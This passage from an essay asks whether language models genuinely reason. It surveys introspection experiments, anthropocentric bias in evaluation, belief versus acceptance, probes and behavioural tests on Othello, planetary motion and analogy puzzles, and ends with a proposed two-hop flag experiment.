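McDermott might have preferred a meaningless name like "G0034-space", but a wishful name does less damage when people use it to decide what to test next. This one came with a theory detailed enough to be proved wrong, and it led to experiments. Dehaene and Naccache suggested tests from human psychology, one of which inspired Anthropic's experiment in which a model had to avoid naming France. They also proposed checking whether the workspace holds information across a delay. In Anthropic's version, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" ends with "river". Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space makes the model worse at this task when other words come between the two, but not when they are adjacent.

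### Can a model's account of itself help?

If models could observe their own processing, researchers could ask them how they got an answer. The mismatched explanation of 36 + 59 is a reason not to simply believe the reply. People do no better in some situations. Dehaene and Naccache mention choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched the option they picked. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that a model's description of how it wrote a creative text is not a valid example of introspection. A model could compose such a description from what people say about writing.

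In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic checked some of models' self-reports by injecting the representation of a known concept into a model's activity and asking whether the model detected anything. The models sometimes detected the injection and named the concept correctly, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best. Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable and dependent on context.

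Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions that such an experiment must meet. The test must require the model to access its own states, so it can't be solvable from the input alone. The model must also represent those states as such, not merely react to them. They re-examined two kinds of experiment and found that neither met the conditions. In one, models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal states, but classifiers given only the input did equally well. In the other, models had to detect tampering with their internal states but couldn't reliably distinguish it from a manipulated input, so they may only have detected that something was unusual.

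In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a stricter definition of introspection. A model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. Their example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. A model could notice that its text looks erratic and correctly conclude that its temperature is high, but anyone else who read the text could do the same. In their experiments, models that seemed to introspect under a looser definition did not meet this one.

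In December 2026, Derek Shiller, one of Butlin's co-authors, reviewed a year of injection experiments in *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026). He also repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. The results were messy, partly because models may deny having mental states due to how they describe themselves as AI systems, regardless of what they can detect. Shiller concludes that factors of this kind can account for much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it. The most plausible candidates for introspection are commercial models that outsiders can't test in this way, so he thinks researchers inside the companies now have to show that their models are different.

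Even if a model could reliably detect injected concepts, that would help only a little in showing whether it reasons. A model that reports that "spider" is active hasn't reported that it used "spider" to reach the answer 8. Self-reports can currently suggest what to look for, but researchers then have to intervene on the model to test whether the report was right.

### The opposite error

People who are cautious about applying human words to models can end up refusing to recognise any capacity that doesn't look human. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two ways this happens. One is to treat every failure on a test as proof that the model lacks the ability, when something unrelated to the ability may have caused the failure. For example, Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than language models at subject-verb agreement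 in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

A dispute about whether models can draw analogies is harder to settle. Webb and colleagues found that models did well on puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, and performance fell. They took this as evidence that models lack a general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which models did badly without a tool. People have to count too, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page. If Webb and colleagues are right, models should do as well as before on a version of the test that doesn't require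 counting.

The other error is what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, which is concluding that a model's ability isn't genuine because it uses a different method from people, even though it performs as well as they do. They use addition to argue against this. A model that looked up every sum in a giant table would not be competent, since it couldn't handle a sum missing from the table, but a model that had learned a general algorithm would be, even if no person had ever added that way. Small networks that use circles to add modulo 113 are a real example of such a model.

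Psychologists who study animals have dealt with both kinds of mistake for more than a century. Their traditional safeguard is Morgan's canon, the rule not to explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. The rule protects against overestimating an animal's mind but not against underestimating it. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the bias of measuring other creatures or machines against an inflated picture of human performance, which makes underestimating them likely. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner finds comparative bias of this general sort in four common criticisms of neural networks: that they need too much data, break easily, can't be understood and exploit their reward without learning real solutions.

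Morgan's canon is also hard to apply to language models, because it isn't obvious which explanation is the lower one. A model that retrieved whole routes would need to store an enormous number of mazes. It would need far less storage if it had learned a procedure for finding routes, even though reasoning sounds like a higher process than retrieval.

Some of the evidence against chains of thought looks weaker when we apply the same standard to people. Suppose a teacher secretly changes a number in a student's notes just before the student writes down her answer, and she still gets it right because she remembers the calculation. On Zhao's measure, that line of her notes could be decorative. But this wouldn't show that she hadn't reasoned, since she may have done so before or while she wrote the line. A line with no effect on the answer is therefore weak evidence against reasoning, though the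 comparison doesn't show that a chain of thought is an accurate record of what a model does.

One could object that humans are the right standard, because human thought is the only undisputed example of reasoning and language models learned from human text. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they treat these as a guide to what to look for and deny that every feature of the human version is required. It is difficult to decide which features are optional. Carrying digits from right to left is surely optional, because a system can add correctly without it. Reasoning does require that the answer depend on the premises, since otherwise the system would give the same answer whatever the premises were.

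## Can internal evidence settle the matter without evidence from behaviour?

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on its premises by editing a model's internal activity, or by changing the question and watching what the model does. Friedman and Duede argue that research on the minds of language models relies too heavily on internal activity. They criticise a common method where researchers list what a belief, desire or intention does in a person, look for an internal state that does those things in a model, and conclude that the model has that attitude. They think this method is too fragile because a state might meet every condition in the situations that researchers happened to test, but turn out to be something else in others.

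### Believing and accepting

Their clearest example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it, which Michael Bratman described in 1992. To accept a claim is to treat it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. A cook may believe that her sauce contains no nuts and serve it all evening. When a guest with a severe allergy arrives, she acts as if it might contain nuts, although she has learned nothing new about the sauce. Beliefs respond to evidence and don't change with context, while what someone accepts can vary with the stakes.

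Existing probes for truth can't tell whether a model believes a claim or only accepts it. Accepted claims also affect a model's output, cover many subjects and have to fit together to some degree, so they could meet much the same conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein set for beliefs. A probe trained on statements like "China is bigger than the Vatican" reads the model's activity when nothing is at stake. To tell which it is doing, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and see which changes how the model treats the claim.

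This is a fair criticism of existing probes, but it doesn't show that internal evidence could never distinguish belief from acceptance. A researcher could record the same internal state under prompts that raise the stakes and under prompts that supply contrary evidence, though Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable examples would be its own research task. Their criticism also matters less for reasoning than for belief, because people draw conclusions from claims they only accept. "Spiders have eight legs" implies that two spiders have sixteen, whether the reasoner believes the claim or only accepts it.

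### Feathers and electric fish

Friedman and Duede propose starting with what a model does across many situations, an approach they call ecologically sensitive behavioural analysis. They treat a conversation as the model's environment. Researchers can vary that environment by changing the model's training or standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, or how much earlier text it receives. The tests should be severe, meaning a model without the ability being tested would almost certainly fail them.

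One of their examples is a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues. The researchers asked models, for instance, whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and let them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated the issue or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. A company can use this result when deciding how long to let a model work unsupervised, even if it hasn't settled whether the model has beliefs.

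The proposal follows a 2017 paper by Krakauer and colleagues, who complained that neuroscientists with new tools for recording and altering brain circuits were neglecting behaviour. They argued that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. They gave a more detailed example of fish that sense their surroundings with a weak electric field. Scientists had applied signals to the whole body of these fish to study how they avoid jamming each other's fields. When scientists watched the fish hunt, they realised that whole-body signals mostly come from other fish, while prey disturbs only a small part of the field. They then applied small, local signals and found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

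Similarly, Anthropic's researchers had to try different tasks to discover that a language model used its "Spanish" state to answer questions about the language but not to continue a Spanish passage.

### The case for looking inside

In 2025, David Chalmers argued for propositional interpretability, which aims to explain an AI system by its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that spiders have eight legs. People predict and influence one another largely by working out what others believe and want, so an accurate account of a model's beliefs and goals could help people predict and influence the model. In a preprint passage that Friedman and Duede quote, Goldstein and Levinstein concede that there is much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but add that "we have perfect internal access" to the models.

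Researchers have perfect access only to the numbers inside a language model, and they still have to work out what those numbers represent. In the published version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein say that a system with beliefs and desires needs stable dispositions to act as well as internal representations. They consider the evidence that language models have such dispositions suggestive but inconclusive.

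The two sides are closer than they first seem. Goldstein and Levinstein need evidence from behaviour to argue that a model with representations has a mind, and Friedman and Duede accept that work on internal mechanisms may produce important results, though they deny that it matters most. They still disagree about where to start, and the best starting point depends on the question. Someone who wants to know when to trust a model can learn a great deal from its behaviour alone. But a claim that the model reasons is a claim about its process, and different processes can produce the same behaviour. Behaviour is useful here for testing what researchers think they have found inside the model.

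### Predicting mistakes

A good account of a mechanism should predict which new problems a model will get wrong. If a model adds by combining an estimate of the total with the last digits, its mistakes on long sums should be in the middle digits of the answer. Right answers are less informative, because any competent method produces them.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to Othello in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They took models that had learned to predict legal moves and trained them further on small, artificial tasks. Each task randomly labelled every board position 0 or 1, and the models had to predict the labels for games they hadn't seen. A model that organises games by their boards should give the same label to two games that reach the same board, and label different boards independently.

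The researchers suspected that the models instead grouped boards by which moves were legal next, since that was all their original training had required. If so, the models should confuse different boards that allow the same moves more often than boards that allow different moves. On a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (perfect separation), their transformer scored 0.63 for boards with different legal moves and 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves. Four other types of network showed the same pattern.

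This result is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which editing Othello-GPT's internal board changed its moves. A model can use a detailed board to choose a move and still rely on a coarser representation when it learns a new task. The further training also changes the model, so the test is better evidence of what a model carries over to new tasks than of how it chose moves before that training.

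### Kepler or Newton?

Vafa and colleagues also asked whether a model that predicts the motion of planets has learned the law behind it. Johannes Kepler could predict planetary orbits from the fact that they are ellipses. Isaac Newton explained them with a force between two masses, m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub>, at a distance r:

F = G m<sub>1</sub> m<sub>2</sub> / r²

The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. They then trained it further to predict the size of the gravitational force, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19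 m<sub>1</sub>)), which does not depend on distance. When the program was applied instead to predictions from a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law in all five samples.

In a smaller experiment, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, along with the force at ten of the 450. Most of their estimates of the force at the other positions were poor, but the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces.

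The main experiment is good evidence that the transformer had not learned Newton's law in a form it could apply to a new task. It doesn't show how the transformer predicted the orbits so well. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a simpler version of the problem, varying how many past positions each model was given. They then used linear probes to look inside the models for forces and for the dimensions of the ellipse. The table shows roughly how much of the variation in each quantity the best probes explained.

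| Past positions the model could see | Forces | Dimensions of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.8% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the model with the long view fits an ellipse and continues the curve, while the model with the short view calculates forces. The ellipse-fitting model predicted positions more accurately over long periods, so better performance did not show that a model had learned a deeper law. The absence of Newton's law in the ellipse-fitting model did not show that it had memorised its answers either, because fitting an ellipse is also a procedure with intermediate steps.

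The probe evidence is also limited, because probes could recover a good deal about forces from the ellipse-fitting model too, and the researchers didn't edit either model to see which quantities it used. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the force-based model would handle situations unlike its training, but they didn't test this. One test would be to simulate a collision that knocks a planet into a new orbit. A model that calculates forces needs only two positions from the new orbit to continue it, while a model that fits one ellipse to all the positions in its input should go wrong until that input no longer includes the old orbit. If the two models differed in this way, the probe results would be much more convincing.

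### Right answers from unintended rules

Mistakes on new problems can also expose a rule that only happens to work. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied this by testing o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 480 visual analogy puzzles. Each puzzle shows how a rule changes a few coloured grids, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new one. The researchers asked each model for the rule as well as the finished grid.

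When the models received the grids as text, with a number for each colour, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles with the help of programming tools. People who saw the puzzles as pictures solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or relied on a pattern the designers hadn't intended, compared with about 7% for people. (The researchers couldn't classify about a fifth of the people's rules.)

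In one puzzle, the solver had to return the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the least common numbers, sort them and return the second smallest. If the colours in a row are coded as 3, 5 and 8, both rules give 5. The codes are arbitrary, so changing the middle colour's code from 5 to 9 leaves the puzzle the same. The intended rule then gives 9, but Claude's gives 8.

A test like this is worth doing because the written rules are the model's own reports and may not describe how it found the answer. Beger and colleagues found that the rules matched the grids in over 90% of the cases they examined. However, several rules can produce the same grid, and changing the codes would distinguish between them. The researchers say that preliminary experiments on related puzzles suggest models depend too much on the usual codes.

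When the models received pictures, accuracy instead understated how often they could state the intended rule. With tools, o3 stated that rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29%. These are 2025 models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but accuracy can overstate or understate how often any model finds the intended rule.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) studied both behaviour and internal activity. They built 1,600 new puzzles of this type, each with ten grids to solve instead of one. The best openly available model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If it had had a 63% chance of solving each grid, independent of the others, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. The model therefore seems to have found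 a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partial rule, or none, for many others.

Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or removing objects, tended to produce similar activity inside the model. At the layer where this was clearest, a puzzle's activity was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation in 73% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. Matching the puzzles for visual similarity barely changed this result. The effect was much weaker, at 58%, for puzzles whose rules select objects in the same way.

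Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the model uses these states, and suggest testing this by shifting the model's activity on a puzzle towards a different operation. The model's wrong answers could provide another check. If the states guide its answers, it should more often apply the right operation to the wrong objects than the wrong operation to the right objects.

### What success on new problems adds

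Current models are far more capable than the ones in most of these experiments. In 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, and AI helped mathematicians make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The best models still make occasional mistakes on questions that most people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how often, using 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in each group test the same skill with different details. They ran every question six times on each of 18 models, and estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly in four attempts at each.

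| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all sixteen tries in a group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Sixteen correct answers in a row is a demanding standard, and the researchers had chosen questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. People answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time, but the researchers didn't test them on repeated tries. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects, so those errors are weak evidence of how well a model reasons from what it has seen.

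A model that failed one question in a group usually got the others right, so it is unlikely that most of the failures came from lacking a skill altogether. A more relevant finding is that in 8% of the wrong answers, the model either solved a well-known version of a puzzle and ignored the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. In those cases, the model apparently relied more on the resemblance to something familiar than on the question's wording. Behaviour can reveal this because the altered puzzle and the familiar one have different answers.

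If a model solves a problem that nobody has solved before, it can't have memorised the solution, and even Block's lookup machine would need programmers who already knew the solution. The model must have put it together somehow. If the result is a proof, other people or a computer can check that each step follows from the earlier ones.

But the proof doesn't show how the system found those steps. It might have derived them in order, tried thousands of variations and kept the one that worked, or adapted an argument from another field. Part of the process may also happen outside the model. Melanie Mitchell and Subbarao Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that ordinary software often guides a model and checks its output, as Lean, a program for checking proofs, does in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus. Success is evidence for one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first.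 If two procedures would each solve a problem 30% of the time, a solution doesn't change the odds that the system used one rather than the other.

### A combined test for two-hop questions

One experiment can provide both kinds of evidence. Suppose researchers take an openly available model that knows basic facts about ten animals. They invent forty countries and put each animal on four of the flags. They then train the model on statements such as "The flag of Orvane shows a spider", worded in many ways, without mentioning anything else about the animal. They also teach it the colour of each flag.

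The researchers then ask how many legs the animal on Orvane's flag has, what covers its body and what people call its young. The model has to answer without writing out any steps. With forty countries, there are 120 questions, and none can have appeared in the model's training, because the countries didn't exist. The researchers use twenty countries, with two flags for each animal, to find the internal state that represents the animal. They keep the other twenty for the test.

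Before making any edits, the researchers ask the model which animal is on each flag and, separately, questions about each animal, so that they can predict its mistakes. If the model wrongly answers that Orvane's flag shows a hen, and it uses the animal as an intermediate step, it should answer that the animal on the flag has two legs, feathers and chicks, which are all true of hens but not of the animal actually on the flag.

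The researchers also read the model's internal state for the test countries and predict which questions it will fail because the animal appears too late for it to look up the next fact. Suppose the model knows both facts needed for 50 of the 60 test questions, and the animal appears early enough in 40 of those 50. If the model answers 36 of the 40 correctly but only 2 of the other 10, the internal reading has predicted its success. Scores of 30 out of 40 and 7 out of 10 would mean that the reading had almost no predictive value. The researchers should compare whole countries as well as single questions, because the three answers about one flag are likely to succeed or fail together.

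Finally, they swap "spider" for "hen" while the model answers questions about the test countries. The table shows what three explanations predict.

| How the model answers | New questions | If it has the wrong animal for a flag | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has stored answers to whole questions | It guesses | No pattern | No change |
| It linked each country directly to legs, covering and young while learning the flags | Mostly right | All three answers fit the wrong animal | No change |
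| It goes through the animal | Right when the animal appears early enough | All three answers fit the wrong animal | All three answers fit a hen |

The new questions rule out stored answers but not direct links, which could form if learning about Orvane's spider also attached facts about spiders to Orvane. The swap can separate these explanations, but it could mislead by activating a route the model doesn't normally use, which is why the predictions about unedited runs matter. Swapping the animal should also take effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, and it shouldn't change what the model says about the flag's colour.

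Researchers could use the same countries to test whether the model distinguishes a premise it believes from one it accepts only for a quiz. In one conversation, they tell it that Orvane has replaced the spider on its flag with a hen. In another, they ask it to pretend this is true during the quiz. The model should answer "two" to the quiz question about legs in both conversations. When a traveller later asks what is on Orvane's flag, it should say a hen in the first conversation and a spider in the second. The internal state might well be "hen" in both conversations during the quiz. If so, reading it then would not show whether the model had changed its belief or was only pretending.
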